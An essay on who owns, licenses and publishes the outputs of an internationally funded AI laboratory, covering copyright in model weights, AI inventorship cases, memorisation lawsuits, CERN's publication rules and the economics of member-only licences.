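# Who owns, licenses and publishes the results of internationally funded AI research

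## What a joint AI laboratory produces and what the law lets anyone own

A joint facility for AI research is a laboratory or computing centre that several states fund and govern together, with or without companies. The usual comparison is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose founding convention obliges it to publish its results. A joint AI facility would produce models as well as papers. Models are unusual things to fund jointly because anyone who gets a copy can run it, alter it and use it to make further discoveries. The member states therefore have to settle who owns what the facility makes, who may use it and on what terms, and whether to keep some of it within the facility. The European Future AI Initiative is one sign that these questions are under active discussion.

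The founders can write whatever they like into their own agreement, but it will bind only the states and companies that sign. To stop an outsider from copying or using something, the facility must either hold a right that courts recognise or restrict access to it. The law grants such rights very unevenly across the facility's outputs (model weights, code, data, training methods, papers, and the discoveries its models make). No single right covers an AI system as a whole. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists copyright for the code, patents for qualifying systems and methods, and trade secrets for weights and datasets.

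Copyright arises automatically when a person writes something, but it covers the wording and not the idea. A patent covers an invention for about twenty years, and in return the applicant must publish how it works. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information for as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but it gives no remedy against a rival who works out the same thing independently. The European Union also grants a fifteen-year right in databases that took substantial investment to collect, check or present their contents.

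### Weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. They are most of what the laboratory's funding pays for, but it is doubtful whether anyone can own them.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue against copyright in model weights under US law. The US Copyright Office looks for human creative control over a work. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure, but an automatic process sets each weight, and no engineer could say why a given weight is 0.1 and not 0.2. Henderson and Lemley liken this to the Office's treatment of prompts, which it compares to instructions for a commissioned artist. They also argue that weights are functional. US copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and a file of weights is close to a procedure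 for turning inputs into outputs.

Hardly anyone reads model weights, but the same is true of object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, and copyright covers that. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. That seems right, though a laboratory that chose its training data with unusual care would have a better argument for copyright in the weights than one that took the whole web. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors.

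The answer may also depend on the country. British law has a special copyright for computer-generated works, which a laboratory in the UK might try to claim for its weights. According to the research firm AIMultiple, a recent British report proposes abolishing that protection, but it stays in force until Parliament acts. For the EU, Emanuilov and Suksi (2023), in *Open Source AI*, agree that copyright doesn't cover a trained model, but suggest that the database right might if the investment was large enough. That seems doubtful, because the EU directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can access one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the others. In a 2004 dispute over horse-racing data, the EU Court of Justice also held that only money spent gathering existing data counts towards the right, not money spent creating data, and training looks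 a lot more like creating data than gathering it.

A licence matters only where the licensor could otherwise have refused permission. Henderson and Lemley point out that a traditional open-source licence on model weights loses most of its force if there is no copyright in the weights. A contract can still bind the person who clicked "accept", but not a stranger who later finds a copy. When they wrote, no model maker had gone to court for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms of use, so enforcement of those terms was untested.

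The remaining protections are secrecy and physical control of the copy. A facility can offer API access, which lets people use the model over a network while the owner keeps the weights. Trade secret law then helps the facility against anyone who steals them, but that protection ends once the weights are public. Keeping the weights secret also does not protect everything in them, because outsiders can train a rival model on the answers they get, a practice called distillation.

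### Code, data, methods and papers

Copyright covers training scripts and other software that people write, but it's less clear whether it covers software that a model writes. The US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclaim the parts of a work that AI generated. A laboratory whose models do much of its programming may therefore own less of its code than its founders suppose.

Different rights can apply to different parts of a dataset. Most of the text in a training set belongs to other people or to nobody. The selection of that text might attract a thin copyright. However, the US Supreme Court refused copyright to a telephone directory in 1991, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping everything available is any more creative. The EU database right suits a carefully cleaned collection much better than it suits model weights, because the money spent on the collection goes on gathering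 and checking existing material. Emanuilov and Suksi add that the notes and labels people attach to data can qualify for copyright if they are expressive enough.

Copyright doesn't protect a training method, because the method is an idea about how to do something. A patent may be available, but European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such, and American courts are wary of patents on abstract ideas, so the applicant has to tie the method to some technical effect. Infringement can also be hard to detect, because a rival uses the method inside its own data centre and the finished model may show no sign of it. That gives the owner good reason to keep the method secret instead, although a single departing engineer could take it elsewhere.

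When a paper is published matters more than who holds its copyright. Copyright protects the text but leaves anyone free to use the findings. Publication ends any trade secret in what the paper describes, and in Europe it usually also rules out a patent on it, unless the laboratory filed first. The United States gives the inventor a year after publication to file. A body that wants both patents and papers has to delay the papers for a while.

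Authorship depends on custom as much as law. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* describes a technical paper that gets around this by listing only "OpenAI" as its author. The paper is about the Erdős unit distance problem, a geometry question that OpenAI's researchers worked on with a model. A joint facility could sign its papers the same way, though its scientists might object to losing individual credit.

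### Discoveries that models make

In October 2026 OpenAI gave the clearest demonstration so far that discoveries can be an output in their own right, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, that two others depended on it, and that OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. The rest stayed up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming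 language in which a computer can check each step.

Hardly anyone could own these results. A theorem cannot be patented, copyright doesn't cover mathematical facts, and where a model wrote the text, even the wording may lack the human author that US copyright requires. OpenAI therefore gave up very few legal rights by publishing the results. It did not publish the model, although it says it is working towards a responsible release.

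The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had asked AI companies a week earlier to stop testing hard problems on private models. It warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI put the price of finding the solutions in an earlier batch of results, published in August as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, at roughly $2,000 in total at its commercial rates. When discoveries are that cheap to make, access to the model is worth more than any one of them. A joint facility could publish every theorem its model proves and still keep nearly all of the advantage, so a promise to "publish the results" doesn't settle the larger question of who can use the model.

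Published manuscripts may still need experts to interpret them, and that work also needs funding. Later that October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of the new ones.

### Why a machine cannot be the inventor

Ownership is simpler in mathematics because there is nothing to patent. A new drug molecule, however, can be worth a great deal. A patent is the normal way to secure that value, and the application has to name an inventor.

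Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested whether a machine could legally be an inventor. He applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. The main patent authorities turned him down. In 2021 the Legal Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office decided that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. In *Thaler v Vidal* (2022) the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case. The UK Supreme Court reached the same general result in December 2023 and also rejected Thaler's fallback argument that owning a machine entitles the owner to patents on whatever it devises.

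These rulings are narrower than people sometimes assume. Thaler insisted that no human had invented anything. The British judges said the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely accepted that approach in 2024, when it allowed an application that named Thaler as inventor and mentioned that he had used DABUS.

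The open question is how much a human must contribute. Under American guidance from February 2024, which Henderson and Lemley discuss, someone who designed, built or trained an AI system to solve a specific problem might count as an inventor, but someone who merely owned or oversaw it would not. The US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Under its replacement, AI is an instrument, like laboratory equipment, and the test is whether a natural person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and complete idea of it. At a joint facility, chemists who choose a target, steer the search and recognise which candidate matters have a decent claim to be inventors. But if a drug comes from one prompt, as most of OpenAI's theorems did, there may be no human who conceived it, in which case there is no valid patent for the member states to share.

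### What the training data lets a public body release

The facility may own too little of what it produces, and its models may also contain material that belongs to others. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a user can extract a passage word for word, or nearly so. If a memorised song counts as a copy of the song, anyone who distributes the model's weights is also distributing the song.

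Within a week of each other in November 2025, two courts gave opposite answers on whether an AI model contains copies of the works used to train it. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left a claim of secondary infringement against the finished model (Tobitt, 2025). To win it, Getty had to show that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy" under British law. The judge accepted that a model could in principle be an article, as the law firm CMS notes, but she found that Stable Diffusion held no copies of Getty's pictures. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes the ruling that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy".

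The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion in a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for music, brought against OpenAI. It found that the company's models contained the lyrics of well-known German songs, since simple prompts could reproduce them, and held that fixing the lyrics in the weights was itself an act of reproduction. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Emanuilov and Suksi had argued in 2023 that this exception should cover whatever a model needs to memorise to work well, but the court refused to extend it that far. In a later GEMA case, against the music generator Suno, a Munich court again accepted the results of ordinary prompting as proof of what a model retains.

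Neither ruling is final. A High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, citing "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The question for the Court of Appeal is what "infringing copy" means, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025). The Munich judgment came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal. A related case, *Like Company v Google*, is pending before the EU Court of Justice, whose Grand Chamber heard it in March 2026.

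Some of the disagreement is about facts. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that there is no general answer to whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work, because memorisation varies by work and by model. Given fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) from anywhere in the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta released, produces the next fifty verbatim with a probability above 95 percent. Many models produce nothing substantial from the novel *Sandman Slim* after thousands of attempts. Other works fall between these extremes and come out only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts, which had not yet faced the question, to find a copy in the weights only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the American lawsuits, though he had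 no clients by July 2026, and the prediction does not especially favour those companies.

On this view the two European results are roughly consistent, since the model produced the lyrics on request and the judge in London found no stored pictures. That doesn't help a laboratory much, because it would have to test its model against every protected work it might have used, with extraction methods that keep improving.

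The risk is also greatest for the most open form of release, publishing the weights. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model does contain a copy, downloading the weights makes another one, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the copied passage. An American court might still excuse it as fair use. A facility that offers only API access can block the passage or swap in a retrained model, but one that has published its weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. If the facility has members in both Britain and Germany, a cautious legal department would probably plan for the Munich ruling to apply.

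Funders' requirements to share AI models have reduced the data that some European public projects can train them on. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) draws on eight interviews with people from seven initiatives, most of them publicly funded. EU law gives research organisations a broad exception for text and data mining for scientific purposes, and gives everyone else a narrower one that lets rights holders opt out. Funders often require that businesses be able to use the finished model, and several teams concluded that this took them outside the research exception, although they are research institutions. The team behind PLLUM, a family of Polish models, relied on the narrower exception for this reason, and the German consortium SOOFI switched to it.

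The training data is even harder to release. The HPLT project spent six million euros cleaning web text in 200 languages and produced a 50-terabyte collection, but it remains uncertain whether the project may lawfully share it. GPT-NL, a Dutch model, left out Wikipedia because Wikipedia's licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms, and it was unclear whether a model is an adaptation. These examples come from eight interviews with developers who want wider copyright exceptions, so they are not a neutral survey, but the spending and the omitted data are real.

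### Open weights and open source

The word "open" needs care because it may refer only to a model's weights. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, whether or not the training data and code are public. The weights alone are enough to run and adapt the model, but not to find out what went into it or to build it again.

Full open source requires more, and people disagree about how much. Emanuilov and Suksi propose three tests: the developer should disclose the architecture, the weights and the make-up of the training data; explain the building process well enough that others with sufficient computing power could repeat it; and let outsiders verify the path from data to finished model. The French company Pleias comes close by opening its data, training process and weights, and accepts that its models are less capable as a result. Drabczyk and Tarkowski found that European public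 projects agree only on the minimum, which is open weights. A treaty that obliges a facility to "open-source its models" would need to specify which standard applies, since copyright may permit one and forbid another.

### Background, results and four separate questions

Research contracts divide intellectual property (IP) by when and where it arose. Background IP is what a participant owned before the project or developed outside it. Generated IP is what the project creates. An access right lets a participant or funder use IP that someone else owns, free or for a fee. A company that joins a facility will want to keep all its rights in its background IP, and the states will want an access right to as much of it as they need to use the results.

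One can usually tell background from results in a machine tool or a chemical process, but this is harder with an AI model. The Slovenian project GAMS took a base model trained mostly on English and continued training it on Slovene text, and nobody could now separate the original contribution from the new one in the model's individual parameters. If a company supplies the starting model for a joint facility, every later model built from it will contain that background, so the parties should agree beforehand on what that means for their rights.

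Arguments about joint research also tend to confuse four questions: who owns a result, who may use it, who may see it, and who decides. The answer to one need not settle the others. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs owns the rights in PLLUM, yet the models are open source and businesses can use them. GPT-NL offers its model free to researchers, charges commercial users, and commits to publishing its code and data. Anyone can read a patent, but using the invention requires the owner's permission. API access lets people use a model they cannot inspect. The mathematicians in Princeton could ask OpenAI to change its habits, but the decision remained OpenAI's. Likewise, a member state may own a fifth of a model on paper and have no say over its release.

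### An invented facility and its four outputs

Suppose that five states and one company set up a laboratory together. After some years it has produced four things.

The laboratory has a general model that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on its own. It also has a new training method that would let anyone who knows it build a comparable model with far less computing power. Its third result is a drug candidate, a molecule proposed by the model that looks promising in lab tests but has not yet been tried on patients. The fourth is a tool that searches software for security flaws, which would be as useful to someone breaking into a hospital's network as to the team repairing it.

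## The case for open publication on the CERN model

The simplest rule for the five states and their company would be to publish all four outputs. Anyone could then use them, and the members would need a special reason to withhold anything. Supporters of this rule usually point to CERN, which has had a duty to publish since 1954 and has become the world's leading particle physics laboratory.

Advocates of open publication argue in part that the public has already paid for the research, so it shouldn't have to buy the results back from a company. CERN's (2020) open data policy for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its main accelerator, cites a "moral and fiduciary responsibility" to scientists everywhere as well as to the member states. Strictly, though, payment gives a claim only to the citizens of the member states. Sharing with everyone else needs another reason, for instance that it costs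 the members very little. It also invites free-riding by states that never contributed.

Scientists also have reason to favour open publication, because they can't check a result they can't see or build on one they can't use. Particle physicists have long posted free drafts of their papers online. *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (Giffoni, Colnot and Sirtori, 2024) cites a finding by Gentil-Beccot and colleagues that these drafts brought an immense advantage in citations, while publishing in open-access journals brought no discernible one. Physicists may post their better papers more readily, and citations measure attention rather than truth, but early free access seems to matter more than the type of journal. For an AI model, a paper is not enough, because someone with only API access can't see its training data or examine its internals to find out why it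 fails.

Supporters also want to reduce a few companies' control over AI. CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, warned in *AI made in Europe* (2023) that Europe was coming to depend on technology that a few foreign firms develop mostly for short-term profit. It compared the situation to the 1990s, when governments decided not to leave the human genome to a single company. A hospital or small business that has a model's weights can run it without asking anyone's permission. But a publicly owned model behind an API would also weaken the companies' position, so this is at least as much an argument for public provision as for open publication.

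The remaining argument is that a duty to publish keeps a laboratory civilian, since defence ministries rarely want to pay for work that their adversaries can read. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, the theoretical physicist John Ellis describes how CERN applies its ban on military work. When he and a Director-General visited a foreign research group, the talks ended early because the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN turned down another institute that worked on ballistic missiles. Some of its partners do both civilian and military research on campuses divided by a fence, and CERN works only with the civilian side. Ellis regards the duty to publish as a further obstacle to military partnerships. He credits CERN's distance from military work with making it a global centre, where teams from India and Pakistan,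 or Iran and the United States, have worked on the same site.

Open publication makes it difficult to run a secret weapons project inside the laboratory, but it does not stop an army from using what the laboratory publishes. This limitation matters much more for an AI model than for a measurement of the Higgs boson.

### What Marcus, CLAIRE and LAION would publish

All these arguments appear in calls for a "CERN for AI", but the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *How to lobby for large international science projects* describes the visions behind those calls as partly clashing, and they also differ on publication.

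Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who had founded an AI company, proposed applying the CERN model to AI research in the *New York Times* in 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small for hard problems such as teaching machines to read, and that company laboratories were too busy with narrow ones such as placing advertisements. He envied the physicists at CERN because they shared their results with the world, and he wanted AI to become "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few". He did not say whether that meant papers, code or trained models. In 2023, Marcus recast the idea around safety in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, arguing that large companies have too little financial interest in some of the problems.

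CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, asked in its 2023 statement for state-of-the-art AI research and technology to be "available broadly and publicly", and for infrastructure that the public owns and operates. Later that year, CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics set out a more detailed plan in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They estimated the public cost at roughly 100 billion euros over six years, which is about twelve times CERN's budget per year. They aimed to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI by 2030, but the plan has no rule on publishing the resulting models.

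Hoos and Irgens, who lead the CLAIRE network, have since listed six reasons for CERN's success: its founding treaty, its independence from industry and from any single government, a council that seats both scientists and officials, stable long-term funding, a single site, and visiting scientists who take home what they learn. They don't list open publication. CLAIRE seems to value CERN mainly as a way to fund and govern a large laboratory, and a facility could copy all six features without publishing its model weights.

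The fullest demand for openness came from LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets for training AI. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called for an international facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, overseen by democratically elected institutions. It would develop open-source models comparable to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Researchers would also get access to the training data so that they could work out what the models had learned. Small companies could adapt the models and keep control of the weights and data. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) welcomed the plan as democratic because elected bodies would oversee the work and anyone could use the product.

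Even LAION's proposed facility would restrict some work. It would contain safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where recognised experts would handle high-risk developments. Their safety findings would be public. Schuhmann and colleagues did not explain what should happen to a model that turned out to be dangerous, in which case the promise of open source would conflict with the security restrictions. The petition closed with 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as unsuccessful.

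### How CERN's rule works

CERN's duty to publish comes from one sentence in Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The sentence bars the organisation from military work and requires that its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The wording was unchanged when Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), printed it.

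The duty is hard to remove because an amendment takes effect only after every member state has accepted it in writing, so a majority could not remove it by vote as it could an ordinary policy. Article III of the Convention has a narrow security exception, which lets a member state withhold information it already has if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. The exception gives CERN no general licence to hold back its own results.

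Article II sets no deadline for publication. It covers the results of experiments and theory, but not how CERN should treat the magnets, electronics and software that its engineers invent along the way. Most of CERN's practice has developed around questions that Article II leaves open.

#### The World Wide Web

The best-known example is the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed at CERN. On 30 April 1993 CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights in three pieces of it and put them in the public domain: a simple browser, a basic server and a library of common code. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) presents the release as a deliberate choice to encourage common standards, and arguably a consequence of Article II.

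CERN changed its approach the following year. Smith and Flückiger recount in *Licensing the Web* that supporters of free software had pointed out that if CERN gave up ownership, a company could turn the code into a proprietary product and deny users the freedoms they had started with. Flückiger, who took over the Web team when Berners-Lee left, released the next version of the server in November 1994 under a licence instead. CERN kept the copyright and gave everyone a permanent right to use and modify the software at no cost, provided they credited CERN. It later found even this too permissive, because people could still release their improved versions on closed terms. For most of its software it now recommends "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who redistributes the code or a modified version to pass on the same freedoms.

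So CERN learned to use ownership to keep its software open. A joint AI facility may be unable to do the same with model weights. A copyleft licence depends on copyright, and if Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have none, a company that obtains a copy indirectly could improve the model and keep the improved version closed. The facility would have no copyright with which to prevent this, just as CERN had none after it put its web software in the public domain in 1993.

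#### Data from the collider

CERN opens the LHC's data gradually, under a 2020 policy that distinguishes four levels. Published results are free to read immediately, together with supporting data. Each experiment chooses when to release simplified samples for teaching. For the data needed for serious research, which software has already calibrated and reconstructed from the detector signals, the experiments aim to start releases within five years of the end of a run. They may withhold these data while their own analyses are active, and they promise the full sets only when the collaboration closes. The raw data are mostly not released, because the volume is enormous and outsiders would lack the knowledge to interpret them. Even members of the collaborations have no general direct access to them.

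The delay exists partly because universities around the world build and staff the detectors in return for the first chance to make discoveries with them. According to Dirk Duellmann's account of the draft policy, the embargo was meant to protect both that first use and the way the collaborations raise money. The four main experiments endorsed the policy unanimously (CERN, 2020), which they might not have done had it required immediate release. By October 2024, the public portal held about 5.5 petabytes of LHC data (CERN, 2024), although ALICE, one of the four experiments, had not yet released its research data there.

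A member state could ask for a similar five-year head start at an AI facility. Proton collision data loses little by being released five years late, but a five-year-old language model is mostly of historical interest. Unless the drafters cut the embargo to months, it would amount to secrecy in AI, even though the same delay counts as openness in physics.

#### Patents and licences

CERN also patents inventions and licenses them to companies, sometimes exclusively. Its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) explains how this fits with Article II. Spreading a technology takes priority over earning money from it when the two conflict, but a patent is sometimes the best way to spread it, because a company may not invest in a product that its rivals can copy.

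Staff who invent something useful outside particle physics should report it before they publish. CERN's experts then have four weeks to tell the inventor whether they will seek a patent. They consider one if the invention has real commercial potential and a patent would make it more attractive to companies. CERN may grant an exclusive licence when bringing the product to market needs heavy investment, or when an industrial partner has paid for all of the research. The licensee keeps its exclusivity only if it exploits the technology, and CERN always keeps free use for its own science. Commercial licensees normally pay a share of their revenue, but CERN has sometimes waived this. Intellectual Property Watch's *European Nuclear Lab CERN Launches New Easy IP Plan* (2012) describes a scheme under which firms could take royalty-free licences, exclusive or not, while CERN kept the patents and a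 say in how the firms used the technology.

Two further rules make CERN's sharing less universal. CERN transfers nothing for military applications, and it gives preference to industry in its member states. Under its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, it will favour open science and open-source software "while protecting critical assets and data", as well as partnerships that bring a better return to the states that fund it.

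CERN's rules make openness the default, with exceptions for delayed publication, patents and the members' own industry. These exceptions could do much to reassure a government that wants a "CERN for AI" but worries about giving everything away.

### Why openness costs physicists little

CERN can keep this default because its main results, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, have little direct commercial or military value. The inventions that companies want tend to come from building the machine, and CERN's patent applications cover that work. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the German laboratory DESY, argues in the collection by Altmann and colleagues that investment in fundamental research has little connection to military activities. He gives this as a reason to keep such research civilian, but it also helps to explain why keeping it civilian and open has been politically easy.

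The Web is the obvious counterexample, since few inventions have created more commercial value. But CERN gave it away before anyone knew what it would be worth, hoping for better networking standards. The article in the *CERN Courier* suggests that CERN would do the same today knowing the consequences, though under a modern open-source licence. That may be so, but no finance ministry has ever had to approve such a decision. The members of an AI facility would know from the start that they were giving away something valuable.

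There is a second difference, which I think matters more than the money.

CERN publishes its results but keeps control of the collider, so physicists who want to run experiments there have to accept its terms. This lets CERN end cooperation with an institute without cutting off access to its papers. Its Council decided in 2023 not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, as Altmann and colleagues recount with regret, but physicists there can still read every paper. An AI model is both a result and an instrument, so anyone who downloads the weights gets both. A treaty that borrowed the wording of Article II of the CERN Convention would leave lawyers to argue over whether weights count as "results".

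### Public models that are already open

Publicly funded teams have released language models openly, so there is some direct evidence on whether this works for AI.

BigScience, an international workshop of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released the language model BLOOM in July 2022. French research bodies gave the project computing time worth an estimated three million euros on a public supercomputer, not counting the researchers' salaries. BigScience published the weights, the code and extensive documentation, but only part of the training text. The licence lets anyone use and modify the model but forbids some uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Users who pass the model on must apply the same restrictions. BLOOM therefore has open weights but is not open source in the usual sense, which does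 not allow limits on what people use the software for.

Newer models soon overtook BLOOM, but others still used its design. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg based the architecture of its language model, BloombergGPT, on BLOOM's, but did not release its own model. Supporters of openness can fairly count this as reuse, though it does little to limit the power of companies.

Apertus, a Swiss model, is more open. Researchers at the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with partner institutions and trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer. Apertus is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, which has more than 800 researchers. The model is hard to price because the team used a national machine, but they estimated that training the larger 2025 version would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that version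 1.5 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and has no list of forbidden purposes. The team documents the training data, source code and development process, and excludes data from websites that have opted out, even if they did so after the data were collected.

In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo, as an option for tens of millions of users. The makers of open models seldom learn how people use them, but Lumo's users can agree to send anonymous feedback to the Apertus researchers, who had never had such data from real use before. Proton's director of AI, Eamonn Maguire, said that a European model also has to be competitive if people are to use it.

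OpenEuroLLM is closest to a joint facility in form, because it crosses borders and includes both public bodies and companies. Twenty organisations started it in February 2025 with a budget of 37.4 million euros, including 20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. They plan to release models for all the EU's official languages, with the code, documentation and evaluation results, and as much of the data as the law allows. Their early releases included small reference models for single languages, made with the HPLT project. These were meant to help researchers compare datasets, not for the general public, so they provide little evidence of demand.

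The three projects show that public bodies can publish models and that companies will use them. They are weaker evidence that a large joint facility would publish its models. None produced a model that led the field, so no government had to give away an advantage over its rivals. CLAIRE's moonshot would cost more than 2,500 times as much as OpenEuroLLM, and ministers who had spent that much might be less willing to let anyone download the results for free.

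### The objection that AI is unlike physics

Critics of the CERN comparison have arguments besides commercial value, and an assessment from Chatham House, the London policy institute, sets out several. Unlike the pure science done at CERN, the safety of an AI system depends on values and on how people use it, and some risks appear only after someone deploys it. CERN has the best equipment in its field, but a new AI institute would probably lack the most capable models and would rely on companies to share information they would rather keep private. If the companies did share their models, copies might spread before anyone had tested them properly. The leading laboratories are also in the United States and China, which show little willingness to pool their work.

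The usual reply is that the facility could leave frontier models, the most capable ones, to others and concentrate on safety and basic research, where openness does more good and less harm. Chatham House suggests that such a body might supply public resources such as benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. Companies tend to underproduce these because everyone benefits from them, as Marcus also argued in 2023. A facility that did want to train frontier models could separate that work internally from its safety and basic research. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes tiers of security and access, with sensitive research at the top and more open work below.

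This reply is partly right. A benchmark or a theorem about learning can be published under terms very like Article II. Other projects are harder to assign to a tier, because safety researchers often need to study the strongest models, and a paper on how to make a model follow instructions may also show how to make it more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became one of the main methods used to build commercial chatbots. Someone would have to decide which tier each project belonged to, and a narrower open tier would do less to reduce the companies' control over the technology.

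### The open rule and the four outputs

For the hypothetical laboratory, the new training method is the easiest case. It is an ordinary scientific result, so the laboratory would write it up and publish the code, perhaps after its lawyers spent a few weeks considering a patent. Science could gain a lot, but the gain to small users is less certain, because a method that saves computing power is worth most to the companies with the most computing power, which are the ones LAION wanted to restrain.

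Supporters of openness disagree about the general model. LAION would release the weights and give researchers access to the training data. Others could follow CERN's practice more closely by treating the model as a scientific instrument, publishing everything learned with it, and letting scientists from any country apply to use it. Releasing the weights gives outsiders independence, but the laboratory can't undo the release if people misuse the weights or a court finds copyrighted songs in them. The second approach leaves control with the member states, so it gives up much of what LAION asked for.

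Immediate publication would probably harm the drug candidate most. The laboratory would lose its patent in most of the world, and a company may then be unwilling to pay for trials. CERN's policy offers a sensible alternative, in which the laboratory files for a patent first, publishes soon afterwards, and licenses the molecule exclusively to a firm that loses its rights if it drops the project. The laboratory's scientists would keep free use of the molecule, and firms from the five states would get preference.

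The tool that finds security flaws fits the rule worst. Because Article II has no deadline, the laboratory could give the tool to software maintainers first, so they can repair the flaws it finds before anyone else gets a copy. But new software brings new flaws, so there might never be a safe date for general release. The ban on military work wouldn't help, since the people who break into hospital networks are mostly criminals. The security exception in Article III wouldn't help either, because it covers only information that a member state already holds. If the five states copied CERN's Convention word for word, they would eventually have to publish the tool.

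## The case for licences reserved to member states

The five states could also keep the four outputs for themselves. Under a member-only licence, the states that fund a facility, and usually their firms and researchers, may use what it makes. Everyone else has to join, buy access or do without. Most supporters of this rule would sell or give outsiders some of the benefits, but on terms that the members set.

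Governments join such projects to get something they would otherwise lack. Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues made this case for middle-sized economies in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* in November 2025. They put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. A country that can't train its own frontier models can adopt American or Chinese ones, but it then risks the supplier holding back its best systems, restricting the service or imposing worse terms of trade. If it limits its use of them instead, it falls behind economically and militarily. Martinet and colleagues want these countries to pool their computers, data and talent, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

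This is only an argument for having a good model, and releasing the weights openly would work just as well. The argument for exclusive licences is that somebody has to pay for the model first.

### Free-riding in numbers

Suppose each of the five states pays €2 billion a year, and each state's contribution is worth €1 billion a year to every state with access to the results. When all five pay, each gets €5 billion a year in benefits, a net gain of €3 billion.

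Now one finance minister stops paying. The other four contributions still produce a benefit of 4 for every state with access. If the results are open, the state that stopped gets 4 for nothing, which beats the 3 it had before. If the results are reserved to members, it gets 0. The same comparison holds as more states drop out:

| States paying | Net gain of each payer | Gain of a non-payer, open results | Gain of a non-payer, reserved results |
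|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the results are open, a state that leaves saves 2 and loses only 1, however many others still pay. If all five states leave for this reason, they lose a combined gain of 15. If the results are reserved for members, a state gains 3 by staying and 0 by leaving, so the coalition holds.

Reserved results also give the members some influence over outsiders. A sixth state that joined would contribute 2 and get a benefit of 6, a net gain of 4, so it should accept any membership rule that reduces that gain by less than 4. Such a rule might limit its training of powerful models.

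Exclusion doesn't help start the project, though. The first state to pay would lose 1 and the second would only break even, so somebody has to bring three states together before membership is worth having.

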